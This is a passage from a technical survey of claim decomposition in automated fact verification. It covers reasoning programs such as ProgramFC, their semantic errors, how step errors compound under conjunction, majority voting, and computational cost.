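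The paper also argues for an alternative to splitting claims. It trains a 770-million-parameter version of FLAN-T5 on 35,000 examples, including 14,000 synthetic ones that require a checker to consider every fact in a sentence. The model scored 74.7 percent on whole claims, almost as high as GPT-4, and splitting the claims lowered its score by 1.4 points. Splitting apparently doesn't help a model that has already learned to check every part of a claim.

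Training also helps on multi-hop claims. Bu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write structured reasoning in a single pass, and it averaged 71.0 percent accuracy across HOVER and EX-FEVER, against 64.3 percent for the same model with ProgramFC. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CRAVE*, had a language model argue both for and against a claim, then trained a small classifier to decide between the two arguments. On four-hop claims with gold evidence, this scored 72.86, against 65.69 for ProgramFC and 59.10 when the language model made the decision itself. *CRAVE* lists the ProgramFC figures as accuracies, although they are macro-F1 scores from the 2023 paper, but this makes little difference because the labels are nearly balanced. These trained systems all need thousands of labeled claims, whereas a planner needs about 20 examples.

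Splitting a claim too finely can also cause errors, according to work by Hu and others from 2025 cited in *CREDENCE* (2026). A fragment can lose the context that made it checkable, as when the ghost town of Emery becomes "Emery". *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting improves verdicts only when each sub-claim comes with evidence selected for it.

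### Where splitting still helps

The strongest remaining argument for splitting claims applies to long claims with complete evidence. When the gold documents were present, GraphCheck's advantage over direct prompting grew from 0.9 points on two-hop claims to 3.4 points on four-hop claims. Direct prompting also gets worse as claims get longer in nearly every test. GPT-4o-mini lost 7.8 points between two-hop and four-hop claims even with all the documents. But methods that split claims usually get worse too, and ProgramFC lost 11.4 points in the same experiment.

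A second argument concerns small models, for which the right amount of splitting seems to differ from one model to another. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measured it with a quantity they call atomicity:

atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the statement)

A statement with one fact has atomicity 0, one with two facts has atomicity 1, and one with four facts has atomicity 2. Lu and colleagues also allow −1 for fragments that are partly empty, such as "String exists" for a book called *The String*. They built test statements at each level by merging single facts in pairs, then gave them to three models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. They measured a model's confidence in each verdict as the difference between the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false". Confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.88.

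Different models were most confident on statements with different numbers of facts. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model with retrieved evidence did best on statements with two facts. Many systems use prompts that split every sentence into single facts, which is too fine a split for this model.

Lu and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether to split each statement further, rewarding splits that made the verifying model more confident. The learned rule raised accuracy by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large gain, but the comparison was with fixed splitting prompts. The statements were also merged lists of facts about the same topic, without the chains of unnamed people and works that make HOVER hard.

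The finding is awkward for ProgramFC because its planner works from examples that people wrote without considering which model would carry out the steps. ProgramFC gives FLAN-T5 the same program whether the model has 80 million parameters or 11 billion, though the larger one could probably handle bigger steps. A program written for a strong model might need only two steps where one for a small model needs five.

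Claims with numbers are a third case. Venktesh, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *QUANTEMP*, collected 15,514 real claims about quantities and dates from 45 fact-checking organizations. Each has one of three labels: true, false or conflicting. They compared three ways of searching for evidence:

- searching with the whole claim,
- searching with the steps of a ProgramFC program,
- searching with yes-or-no questions in the style of an earlier method called ClaimDecomp.

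GPT-3.5 wrote the programs and the questions. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model then read the claim, the questions and three pieces of evidence, and gave a single verdict.

Macro-F1 was 52.48 with the whole claim, 53.43 with ProgramFC's steps and 57.12 with the ClaimDecomp questions. Venktesh and colleagues found the gain from the questions statistically significant. Splitting helped most on claims that compare quantities, where the score was 40.72 for the whole claim, 49.02 for ProgramFC's steps and 53.59 for the questions. ProgramFC's steps did worse than the whole claim on claims about dates and claims about ranges of values.

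These figures measure how well splitting a claim helps find evidence, since nobody ran the programs. RoBERTa reached each verdict from all the evidence together, without a Boolean formula. The experiment supports a mixed design, in which sub-questions are used to find the evidence and one model reads all of it. It also shows that how the claim is split matters, since two methods using the same GPT-3.5 model differed by 3.7 points.

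The programs sometimes failed to split the claim. One false claim was that American families earning $86,000 would pay an average of $794 more in tax under a Republican plan. In fact, the increase applied to only a small share of such households. The program had one `Verify` step that repeated the claim, and the system labeled it "conflicting". The ClaimDecomp version had separate questions about the amount and the income group, and the system correctly labeled the claim "false".

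### Calls, seconds and dollars

A program costs several times as much as a direct prompt, whatever it does for accuracy. Pham and colleagues timed three splitting systems on HOVER, all using Llama 3:

| System | Calls, 2-hop | Calls, 4-hop | Seconds, 2-hop | Seconds, 4-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramFC | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| FOLK | 4.5 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 11.1 |
| VeGraph | 6.2 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 12.8 |

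The figures for ProgramFC are for a single program, because they show exactly one more call than searches, and that extra call writes the program. For a four-hop claim, five programs would need about 25 calls and 20 searches, and would take about 43 seconds if they ran one after another. Direct prompting needs one call and one search. Pham and colleagues didn't time it, but ProgramFC averaged just under two seconds per call, so a direct verdict would probably take about that long. Running the programs in parallel would reduce the waiting time but not the number of calls or searches.

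Providers usually charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so comparing the number of calls underestimates the difference in cost. With Jeon and Lee's settings, five programs that each make four searches read up to 200 documents in total, compared with five documents for direct prompting.

*MiniCheck* reports that checking its 13,000 claims with GPT-4 cost $107 when the claims were whole and $212 when they were split, and that splitting them gained 0.3 points. The paper's own small model checked them for 24 cents. GPT-4's price is long out of date, but the ratio between the first two costs doesn't depend on it.

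The direct-first hybrid saves some of this money. In Jeon and Lee's experiment, direct prompting settled 45 percent of four-hop claims on its own. At Pham and colleagues' rate of five calls per program, a hybrid would average about 3.7 calls per four-hop claim with one program, against 5.0 for ProgramFC alone, and about 15 with five programs, against 25. RRC needs two calls for most claims and a third when its confidence is low, regardless of the claim's length.

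## Programs that do not say what the claim says

A program can follow the notation exactly, run to the end and return a verdict, yet check a different statement from the one in the claim. Its calls and searches are then wasted. The interpreter can't detect the mismatch because it only carries out the steps. Whether those steps express the claim depends on the planner.

### Equivalent programs

A reasoning program is equivalent to its claim if it would return the correct verdict whenever every step is answered correctly. This has to hold whatever the facts are, because the planner writes the program without access to them. A program that gives the right verdict only because of what the facts happen to be is not equivalent.

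Most programs join their checks with "and". Suppose C is the claim and s₁, …, sₙ are the statements that such a program checks. The program is equivalent if both of these hold:

- C ⇒ s₁ ∧ … ∧ sₙ (if the claim is true, every check passes)
- s₁ ∧ … ∧ sₙ ⇒ C (if every check passes, the claim is true)

A program can be too strict, so that a check fails even though the claim is true, or too loose, so that every check passes even though the claim is false. The four-step program for the *Interstellar* claim is neither, but it would have been too loose if Codex had written "A film director was born in Canada" as the third step. James Cameron is a film director born in Canada, so that check would pass no matter who directed *Interstellar*.

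Work on splitting sentences into sub-claims uses similar requirements. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) requires each sub-claim to follow from the original sentence, and the full set to cover every checkable fact in it. Each sub-claim must also make sense on its own, be checkable, and be the right size for the model that will check it. The paper's example of a bad split turns "James was born in 1998" into "James was born" and "1998 exists", which are both true whatever year James was born.

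People often disagree about whether splitting a claim into sub-claims keeps its meaning. Three of the paper's co-authors rated sub-claims without knowing which system had written them. All three agreed in 74 percent of cases on whether the meaning had been kept, the lowest agreement on any of the five qualities they rated. Kekatos and colleagues also found no formal criterion in the literature that guarantees a split preserves truth.

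### An analysis of 300 wrong verdicts

Pan and colleagues sampled 300 HOVER claims for which ProgramFC gave the wrong verdict, 100 for each number of hops, and asked annotators to classify the cause as a syntax error, a semantic error or incorrect execution. A program with a syntax error breaks the rules of the notation and can't run. A program with a semantic error runs but has the wrong content, and the annotators sorted these errors into wrong or missing arguments and variables, wrong structure, and wrong function calls. Incorrect execution means that the program is right but a step returned a wrong answer.

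| Failed claims | Syntax | Semantic: arguments and variables | Semantic: structure | Semantic: function calls | Semantic, total | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 0% | 8% | 19% | 2% | 29% | 71% |
| Three hops | 0% | 20% | 13% | 5% | 38% | 62% |
| Four hops | 0% | 18% | 57% | 2% | 77% | 23% |

Codex evidently had no trouble with the notation. Most failures on two-hop and three-hop claims came from sound programs that returned wrong answers, but on four-hop claims most came from faulty programs. In samples of 100, the rise in semantic errors from 29 percent on two-hop claims to 38 percent on three-hop claims could be chance, but the rise to 77 percent on four-hop claims could not. Errors in program structure account for nearly all of that second rise.

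The prompt may be part of the reason. None of its twenty worked examples has more than two questions and two checks, and only two of the twenty claims are longer than one sentence. One of the faulty four-hop programs in the paper has four questions and three checks, so Codex had to write a longer program than any in the prompt.

The percentages are shares of failures, so the 77 percent doesn't mean that Codex got 77 percent of its four-hop programs wrong. In the main results, with gold evidence and a single program, ProgramFC got about 26, 34 and 34 percent of the two-hop, three-hop and four-hop verdicts wrong. If the 300 failures came from runs like these, which the paper doesn't specify, a rough estimate is that semantic errors accompanied wrong verdicts on about 8, 13 and 26 percent of all claims at each depth.

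The annotators used the category "incorrect execution" only when the program was correct, so it leaves out any wrong answers to the steps of faulty programs. The fall in incorrect execution from 71 to 23 percent therefore does not show that FLAN-T5 answered the steps of long programs better.

The analysis also leaves out every faulty program that returned the right verdict. A verdict has only two values, so faulty programs must often return the right one, as did the spurious programs that Chen and colleagues found in their work on tables. If faulty four-hop programs returned the right verdict about as often as the wrong one, roughly half of all four-hop programs would be faulty, twice the 26 percent above.

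This picture is hard to reconcile with Jeon and Lee's re-run, in which a better planner did not raise the four-hop score. Other differences in their setup may have hidden a gain, and GPT-4o may have copied faults from the worked examples. It may also be that many of the faults the annotators found did not cause the wrong verdicts.

### Six faulty programs and their corrections

Pan and colleagues print six faulty programs, each with a correction. The simplest fault is a missing "not". The claim is that *Bitter Jester* and *The Future of Food* "are not both documentaries about food". Codex's program checks separately whether each film is a documentary about food, then ends with `fact_1 and fact_2`. The correct ending is `not (fact_1 and fact_2)`.

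| *Bitter Jester* is about food | *The Future of Food* is about food | Claim | Codex's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | false | true |
| yes | no | true | false |
| no | yes | true | false |
| no | no | true | false |

If FLAN-T5 answers both checks correctly, the verdict is wrong in all four cases. Only a mistake by FLAN-T5 can make it right.

The closest worked example in the prompt concerns two musicians who "are not a keyboardist", and it puts a "not" inside each check. The program therefore requires that neither plays keyboards, which is a stronger condition than "not both". Applied to the films, the same pattern would reject the claim when exactly one of them is about food.

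ProgramFC can express "not both", but GraphFC, GraphCheck and FOLK accept a claim, or one way of filling in its names, only if every part holds, so they would have to fit the whole denial into a single part. The rule for combining parts can also be wrong for ordinary claims. In its own fact-checking test, *CREDENCE* gives a compound claim the majority label of its sub-claims, so a claim with two true parts and one false part counts as true.

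A program can have a semantic error and still be equivalent to its claim. One claim says that Richard Strauss, the German composer of *Die Nacht*, composed another well-established opera, *Der Rosenkavalier*. Codex wrote a single `Verify` step that repeats the whole claim. Answering that step correctly gives the correct verdict, so the program is equivalent, but it is useless because it does exactly what direct prompting does. The program for the tax claim in QUANTEMP also repeated its claim and had the same defect.

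Pan and colleagues correct the Strauss program by splitting it into two checks, one that he composed *Die Nacht* and one that he composed a well-established opera called *Der Rosenkavalier*. The corrected program leaves out the claim's word "another", which implies that *Die Nacht* is also an opera. *Die Nacht* is a song, so a strict reader would reject the claim, but the program accepts it.

Words such as "another" and "other" depend on what comes before them. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a text about Canada which adds that Queen Elizabeth II is also the queen of 15 other Commonwealth realms. Read alone, the sentence doesn't show that the 15 exclude Canada, and a checker could reject it on finding that she had 16 realms. Wang and colleagues rewrite it to give the full count, including Canada.

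A claim about two films has a similar problem. The claim is that the film Deanna Oliver produced in 1999 grossed $36.8 million domestically, and that the musical film based on the coach Herman Boone "did not". Codex put each sentence into its own check, so the second check has a "did not" without a main verb. The correction checks that the Boone film grossed less than $36.8 million, but the claim is only that it did not gross that amount. *Remember the Titans*, the film about Boone, earned over $100 million in the United States, so it meets the claim's condition on earnings but fails the corrected check.

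Pronouns and phrases such as "this album" cause trouble because each step receives only its own sentence. For example, the claim about the bluegrass album, the musical it inspired and Carmen Cusack's role in that musical also says that the producer was born on 22 June 1944 and that the musical won a Tony award. Codex's program identifies the producer, checks his birth date, and then checks one sentence that begins "This album" and another that begins "This musical". FLAN-T5 cannot tell from these sentences which album or musical they refer to.

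The published correction replaces "This musical" with `{answer_1}`, which holds the answer to the program's only question, the name of the record producer. The last check therefore tests whether the producer had a character originated by Carmen Cusack. The correct answer to that is no, so the corrected program would reject the claim even if it were true.

A program that matches the claim has to start with Cusack:

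```
answer_1 = Question("In which musical did Carmen Cusack originate a role?")
answer_2 = Question("Which album inspired the musical {answer_1}?")
answer_3 = Question("Who produced the album {answer_2}?")
fact_1   = Verify("The musical {answer_1} won a Tony award.")
fact_2   = Verify("{answer_2} is a bluegrass album.")
fact_3   = Verify("{answer_3} was born on 22 June 1944.")
label    = Predict(fact_1 and fact_2 and fact_3)
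```

The answers are *Bright Star*, *Love Has Come for You* and Peter Asher, who was born on that date. *Bright Star* received Tony nominations but no award, so `fact_1` is false and the program rejects the claim. The published correction would also reject it, but for a different reason, the nonsensical check on the producer.

The program for Emery, the ghost town near a city close to the Ohio Turnpike, shows a fault of structure. Shortened, the relevant steps are:

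```
answer_3 = Question("Which city is near Emery?")
answer_4 = Question("Which city is close to the Ohio Turnpike?")
fact_3   = Verify("{answer_3} is near {answer_4}.")
```

The check compares two cities and no longer includes Emery, which makes the program both too strict and too loose. If `Question` returns a city on the far side of Emery from the turnpike, the check can fail even though Emery is near the right city. The check might also pass when Emery is 60 miles from the city in the claim, if the city `Question` returns is halfway between them. Pan and colleagues correct the check to "Emery is near {answer_4}", which removes the fault but leaves `answer_3` unused.

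The sixth claim is that the musician who founded the band Morningwood with Max Green is older than Green. Codex's program finds the co-founder's name but doesn't use it, and its next question is when "the musician" was born. The correction puts the co-founder's name into the final check but leaves Green's date of birth on the other side, so FLAN-T5 has to judge whether a person is older than a date. One question for the co-founder's name and the check "{answer_1} is older than Max Green" would be enough.

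Of the six corrections, only the one for *Bitter Jester* is clearly equivalent to its claim. The annotators who sorted the 300 failures had to make the same kind of judgment each time they decided that a program was correct. Some of the failures they attributed to incorrect execution may therefore have come from program faults they missed.

### Links lost between sub-claims

A split can keep every name in a claim and still lose the connection between them. One of the worked examples in the HOVER prompt does this. The claim is that *Blackstar* is the name of the David Bowie album that he recorded in secret. The program has two checks:

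- David Bowie released an album called *Blackstar*.
- David Bowie recorded an album in secret.

Both statements can be true while the claim is false, because the secret album may be a different one. Bowie also recorded *The Next Day* in secret, so the second check would pass even if he had recorded *Blackstar* in public. Replacing "an album" with "the album *Blackstar*" in the second statement would fix this. Codex received this program as an example to follow for every HOVER claim.

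Huang and colleagues found the same fault when GPT-3.5 split a claim into sub-claims. In outline, the claim is that the daughter of a man named Christopher founded a school and that his sister Kathleen was its principal. According to the evidence, his daughter Elizabeth founded St Hugh's College, but Kathleen was principal of Somerville College. GPT-3.5 wrote separate sub-claims that each mention "the school", so a checker can match the school to St Hugh's in one and to Somerville in the other, and accept the false claim.

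In logical notation, where ∃ means "there is", the claim and the split differ in one letter (the fact that Kathleen is Christopher's sister is left out here):

```
claim:  ∃x ∃y [daughter(x, Christopher) ∧ founder(x, y) ∧ principal(Kathleen, y)]
split:  ∃x ∃y [daughter(x, Christopher) ∧ founder(x, y)] ∧ ∃z [principal(Kathleen, z)]
```

The claim refers to the same school, *y*, throughout, but the split allows *y* and *z* to be different schools. The claim implies the split but the split doesn't imply the claim, so a program that loses this link can accept a false claim. Checking whether each sub-claim follows from the original sentence won't reveal the fault, because both sub-claims about Bowie do.

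GraphFC keeps the link by using the same placeholder for the school in every triple. Huang and colleagues count a claim as supported if and only if one assignment of real entities to all the placeholders makes every triple in the claim match a triple in the evidence. They also require the assignment to be one-to-one, so two placeholders can never stand for the same entity, which is too strict if taken literally. One HOVER claim describes Salman Rushdie both as a novelist and essayist and as the author of *Grimus*. If a model gave each description its own placeholder, the claim would fail the definition even if all of it were true.

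ProgramFC can keep a link by storing an answer in a variable and using it in several steps, but `Question` returns only one answer. Suppose the claim is that an actor who appeared in one film also directed another. Asked who appeared in the first film, `Question` might return one name from a cast of thirty, and the program might then find that this person never directed anything. The answer was correct, but another cast member may have directed the second film. "A perfect answer to every step" is therefore well defined only when each question has a single answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that several entities could fit an unknown in their graphs, but say that the context usually leaves only one. The claim about the Ohio Turnpike is an exception, since a 241-mile highway runs close to many cities.

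Common measures of a good split can miss lost links between sub-claims. *CREDENCE* uses the entity preservation rate, the share of the names, dates and numbers in a sentence that appear in at least one sub-claim. The Bowie split would score 100 percent because it contains both "David Bowie" and "Blackstar". One of the paper's own examples also scores 100 percent, although one of its two sub-claims begins with "He" instead of Albert Einstein's name. A separate check has to find the pronoun. *CREDENCE* also measures how close the sub-claims are in meaning to a reference split, and "David Bowie recorded an album in secret" would probably score high against a reference that names the album.

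### Parts that no step checks

Some programs leave out part of the claim, including both programs about Alfredo Cornejo Cuevas in the FEVEROUS-S prompt. One doesn't check that he was a Chilean boxer. The other doesn't check his date of birth or mention 1959, the year he won his gold medal, so it would accept a false version of the claim that changed only that year.

Omissions are also common in systems that split long texts. *VeriFact* (2025) examined SAFE, a system that splits a language model's answer into single facts and searches for evidence on each. Four annotators checked 451 of these facts and judged 12.7 percent incomplete. They also found that SAFE extracted about 24.5 facts per answer and missed an average of 1.24. *VeriFact* points out that a missing fact can hide a false relation between two things the text mentions.

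With the basic *CREDENCE* prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model kept more than 99 percent of the names, dates and numbers when splitting sentences from Wikipedia, but only 83 percent when splitting news text. The true loss is probably smaller, because the measure relies on matching text and counts a reworded date as lost. The gap still suggests that Wikipedia claims, such as those in HOVER, are easier to split than claims from the news.

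A program can also include part of a claim without checking it, if it uses that part only to find something. Zhao and colleagues describe a claim that refers to "a 2017 American black comedy crime film". The system they examined identified the film as *War Dogs* and replaced the description with the title. *War Dogs* came out in 2016, so the year in the description is wrong, but the rewritten claim no longer mentions a year.

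`Question` steps in ProgramFC can do the same thing. In the example of the documentary about anti-Semitism, the claim gives the wrong year and no later step would check it. Whether such a program is equivalent to the claim depends on what counts as a perfect answer to the question. If `Question` could answer that no such film exists, the next check would fail and the program would correctly reject the claim. But the prompt ends in "The answer is:", which makes FLAN-T5 more likely to supply a name.

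A description in a claim therefore helps identify something and also states facts about it that may be false. To check those facts, a program needs a step such as `Verify("{answer_1} is a 2017 film.")` after the question. Eleven examples in the HOVER prompt contain a `Question` step, and none of them checks the description in the question afterward. In one, the question is which 2004 hockey film a former major league baseball pitcher produced, and the program then checks only who played the coach. It uses the year, the sport and the producer's earlier career only as search terms.

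This fault probably matters on HOVER, where annotators lengthened claims with descriptions and made claims false by altering words. If the altered word is in a description, a program that uses that description only to search will miss the error. The analysis of the 300 failures doesn't count such cases separately.

GraphCheck checks every triple, including those that hold descriptions, such as "(ENT1) is the musician". This closes the gap but makes the verifier stricter. The claim about the film that Buddy Baker scored in 1975 calls the film "critically acclaimed". A system that also had to check the acclaim could reject a true claim because the Wikipedia article doesn't mention the reviews. Jeon and Lee acknowledge that not every part of a claim is worth checking.

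### Claims whose test is not in their wording

All of these claims state, in one form or another, the facts that a checker has to look up. Pan and colleagues call this explicit reasoning and contrast it with implicit claims, such as "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop." Their program for that claim checks whether Aristotle lived before the laptop appeared.

A program that compares dates to check whether Aristotle could have used a device relies on a rule that neither the claim nor the program's steps state, that nobody can use a device before it exists. Given that rule, the dates are enough to decide the claim. But being born too early is only one reason why a person couldn't have done something, so comparing dates is not equivalent to checking the claim in general. For example, the claim that Beethoven couldn't have heard the premiere of his Ninth Symphony is true because he was deaf.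 A program that compared dates would reject it, because he was alive and present at the premiere in 1824. The planner has to identify which fact matters before it can write a useful question.

Codex did badly in Pan and colleagues' preliminary tests on implicit claims, for which they published no scores. The planners available in late 2026 are far more capable and would probably write the Aristotle program without difficulty. Real claims are harder because they often depend on a fact they don't state. For the tax claim in QUANTEMP, a checker had to find out how many of the families would pay the increase, and a program that only repeats the claim will not include that step.

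## How one wrong step changes the verdict

A program can match its claim exactly and still return the wrong verdict, because the model that runs the steps can answer a question wrongly or misjudge a simple statement. Most programs end in an "and", so a single check that wrongly fails turns a true claim into "not supported", however many others pass. A false claim is harder to get wrong, because the mistake has to make the false part pass and all the other checks have to pass too.

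### Four checks at 90 percent

Suppose a program joins n checks with "and", each check is right with probability p, and a mistake in one check has no effect on the others. A true claim passes only if every check is right:

P(accept a true claim) = pⁿ

Now take a false claim with exactly one false part. The program accepts it only if the check on that part is wrong, which has probability 1 − p, and the other n − 1 checks are right:

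P(accept a false claim) = (1 − p) × pⁿ⁻¹

With p = 0.9 and four checks, the program accepts 65.6 percent of true claims and 7.3 percent of false ones. So it rejects about a third of true claims, even though each check is wrong only one time in ten. The table shows how this changes with the number of checks. The last column assumes half the claims are true.

| Checks | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
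|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.090 | 0.860 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.824 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.073 | 0.792 |
| 6 | 0.531 | 0.059 | 0.736 |
| 8 | 0.430 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

Longer programs accept fewer claims, both true and false, so nearly all the added errors are rejections of true claims. If a false claim has two false parts instead of one, a program with four checks accepts it less than 1 percent of the time.

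The two formulas also imply that a long program's "supported" verdicts are much more reliable than its "not supported" verdicts. The first formula divided by the second is p / (1 − p), which is 9 here and doesn't depend on n. On a balanced set of claims, a "supported" verdict is therefore right 90 percent of the time, however many checks the program has. A "not supported" verdict is right 90 percent of the time with one check, 73 percent with four and 63 percent with eight.

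This lean toward rejection depends on checks being as good at passing true statements as at failing false ones. An overly lenient checker might pass 95 percent of true statements and 30 percent of false ones. Four such checks would accept 81 percent of true claims and 26 percent of false ones, so wrong acceptances would outnumber wrong rejections.

Results from the hybrid that runs direct prompting first and GraphCheck second suggest that the lean toward rejection is real. Direct prompting rejected about 720 true HOVER claims. GraphCheck then rejected roughly 69 percent of these, compared with 92 percent of the false claims that direct prompting had rejected. The true claims were probably harder than average, since direct prompting had already failed on them, but GraphCheck's rule of accepting a claim if any order supports it should have made it more lenient.

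### Why the checks are joined at all

Checking a whole claim at once can produce the opposite error, in which the model overlooks a false part because the other parts are true. *CREDENCE* calls this the dominant failure on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. It gives an example of two claims that both say the gene variant APOE4 increases two processes in nerve cells. One says that this causes certain neurons to degenerate, and the other says that it delays their degeneration. One of the claims is false. The model accepted both when it judged them whole, presumably because most of each sentence matched the evidence. When it judged the three parts of the false claim separately, it accepted the first two and rejected the third.

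Splitting the claim helps only if the third part can decide the verdict on its own. Under the majority rule in *CREDENCE*'s own fact-checking test, the system would again accept the false claim. If the parts are joined with "and", one failed check is enough to reject the claim, so a check that fails by mistake can make the system reject a true claim.

Some systems soften the rule by combining scores instead of true-or-false values. The method in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives each statement in a model's answer a support score between 0 and 1, then computes

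hallucination score = 1 − (score₁ × score₂ × … × scoreₙ)^(1/n)

The expression after the minus sign is the geometric mean of the scores. Because of the nth root, an answer with four statements scored at 0.9 gets the same result as an answer with one, so length alone no longer counts against it. A weak statement still lowers the result sharply. If three statements score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.70 but the geometric mean is 0.52. A further rule restores the strictness of "and" in clear cases by setting the hallucination score to 1 if the evidence against any one statement outweighs the evidence for it. The paper accepts more false alarms in return, arguing that a single false statement can make a whole document unusable in an audit.

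### When one step feeds another

The arithmetic so far assumes that the checks fail independently. Some recent systems build this assumption into their design. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which estimates how far to trust a software agent's work, splits a statement into sub-claims that are together equivalent to it and independent of each other given the record of the agent's actions. For example, it splits success at fixing a bug into "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". Those two might well fail separately, but the steps of a ProgramFC program often can't, because a later step contains the answer to an earlier one.

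The *Interstellar* claim becomes true if it is changed to "Both James Cameron and the director of *Arrival* were born in Canada", because Denis Villeneuve, who directed *Arrival*, was born in Quebec. If FLAN-T5 wrongly names Amy Adams, the film's star, as the director, the next step checks whether she was born in Canada. She was born in Italy, so FLAN-T5 correctly returns false, and the program rejects a true claim because one of the model's three answers was wrong.

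For true claims, this dependence does no further harm after the first mistake, because the program already needed a right answer from every step. pⁿ therefore remains a fair estimate if the question counts as one of the n steps. If anything, clustered errors help, since a hard article that causes three mistakes in one program ruins only one verdict, while three mistakes in different programs could ruin three.

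When a claim is false, a wrong name usually fails the next check, and the program still correctly rejects the claim. In the original *Interstellar* claim, FLAN-T5 might name Matthew McConaughey, the film's lead actor, who was born in Texas. The check on his birthplace would then fail, and the system would return the right verdict for the wrong reason. A wrong name leads to a wrong acceptance only if it passes every check. "James Cameron" would pass, and a model given a text about Cameron might well return that name. The program would then check Cameron's birthplace twice and accept the claim.

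The independent model gives an idea of how many right rejections hide a mistake. For a false claim with one false part and four checks at 90 percent, the possible outcomes are:

| What happens | Verdict | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every check is right | Rejected | 0.656 |
| The false part fails, and at least one true part also fails | Rejected | 0.244 |
| The false part passes, but at least one true part fails | Rejected | 0.027 |
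| The false part passes, and so do all the true parts | Accepted | 0.073 |

For a false claim, the verdict is right 93 percent of the time, but all four checks are right only 66 percent of the time, the same as for a true claim. Verdict accuracy on false claims therefore overstates how accurate the steps are.

An early mistake is also hard to detect from within the program. *THOR* (2026), a method for answering multi-hop questions, describes how a plausible error at the first hop becomes the premise of the next search. Later hops agree with that error, so the chain is wrong even though its steps are consistent with each other. The check on Amy Adams has the same problem. The question makes sense, the search finds her article, and the article contains the answer.

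### How much an early error costs

Researchers can measure the effect of early mistakes by running the same chain twice, once with the correct answers to the earlier steps and once with the model's own answers. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this for question answering in *Omanic*, writing 967 four-step questions with four answer options each. One asks which political party in the home country of *Candida*'s author was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of different three-member committees that a group of seven can form. The answers to the four steps are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35, and Fine Gael, which was founded in 1933.

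The models got the fourth and last step wrong 28.3 percent of the time when they were given the correct earlier answers, and 33.0 percent of the time when they used their own. Most of the errors at that step therefore came from its own difficulty, and earlier mistakes added 4.7 points. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the error rates, but they still made more errors on later steps and still did worse when using their own earlier answers.

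This effect is smaller than the pⁿ formula would suggest. When answering directly, the three models in the published step-by-step table (OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) each got 85 to 91 percent of the first three steps right. If those errors were independent, 30 to 37 percent of the questions would contain at least one wrong answer before the last step, but only 4.7 percent more questions failed at the end. Mistakes probably cluster on the hard questions, where the last step often fails anyway. A model can also recover because the answer options always include the right one.

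Whether a model can recover from a wrong value depends on whether the error shows in a later step. If it miscounted the committees as 40, it would look for a party founded in 1928, find none among the four options, and perhaps pick the nearest. If it miscounted them as 42, which is 7 × 6, it would arrive at 1926. Fianna Fáil, another of the options, was founded that year, so nothing in the last step would reveal the mistake.

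Splitting the question still helped these models. GPT-5.4 chose the right option 49.2 percent of the time when asked the whole question directly, and 66.1 percent at the last of the four steps, which has the same answer and options. With step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 70.8 and 79.6 percent. The step figures appear to come from the runs that used the models' own earlier answers, since the three models' average error at the last step matches the 33.0 percent for those runs. However, people had checked every split, which ruled out planning errors, and the answer options at each step gave the model hints that the whole question lacked.

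Comparable measurements for fact verification are scarce. *Fact in Fragments* (2025) argues that splitting a claim once, with a fixed method and no feedback, accumulates errors, especially on multi-hop claims. Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Mitigating error propagation in multi-hop fact verification with logic reasoning*, and *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* cites their work as evidence that errors in intermediate steps compound through a multi-hop pipeline. The *Omanic* result suggests that the size of the effect depends on how easily a later step can recover. In ProgramFC, FLAN-T5 has no answer options and no sign that a name came from an earlier step, so it has little chance of recovering.

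### What a vote can correct

ProgramFC takes the majority verdict of five programs, which ought to cancel some of these mistakes. Suppose each program accepts a true claim with probability 0.656, as in the example with four checks, and the five programs err independently. The majority accepts the claim if three, four or five of them do:

10 × 0.656³ × 0.344² + 5 × 0.656⁴ × 0.344 + 0.656⁵ = 0.774

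The vote would raise acceptance of true claims from 65.6 to 77.4 percent. It would lower acceptance of false claims from 7.3 percent to about 0.3 percent, since three programs would have to pass the false part. Accuracy on a balanced set would rise by more than nine points. Pan and colleagues measured an average gain of only about one point of macro-F1, or 1.5 percent.

The comparison is a little unfair to the vote, because real steps are less accurate than 90 percent. A better test is to choose p so that a single program gets the published score with gold evidence, and then work out what five independent programs would gain. The calculation below treats a two-hop claim as two joined checks and a four-hop claim as four:

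| Claims | p that fits the single-program score | Macro-F1, one program | Predicted with five independent programs | Measured with five programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-hop | 0.80 | 74.1 | 86.1 | 75.65 |
| 4-hop | 0.82 | 65.7 | about 67 | 66.75 |

On two-hop claims, voting gained about an eighth of what it would have if the five programs were independent, so the programs must mostly make the same mistakes. They all use FLAN-T5 with the same documents, and Codex wrote them from the same prompt, so they often contain the same check in nearly the same words. This fits the finding that most failures on two-hop claims came from wrong answers, not faulty programs.

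On four-hop claims the explanation is different, because voting would have gained only a point or two even if the programs were independent. With p at 0.82, a single program accepts only 45 percent of true claims. Because that is less than half, a majority vote would lower the figure to 41 percent, and the entire gain would come from rejecting more false claims. The measured gain of 1.1 points is therefore no evidence that the programs share their mistakes on long claims, though they probably do. The fit is also rough, since it counts some failures caused by faulty programs as wrong answers.

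A unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it seems. Five matching verdicts would be strong evidence if they came from independent checkers, but when one reader produces all five from the same documents, a single mistake may account for all of them.

### Rumors with known answers for every part

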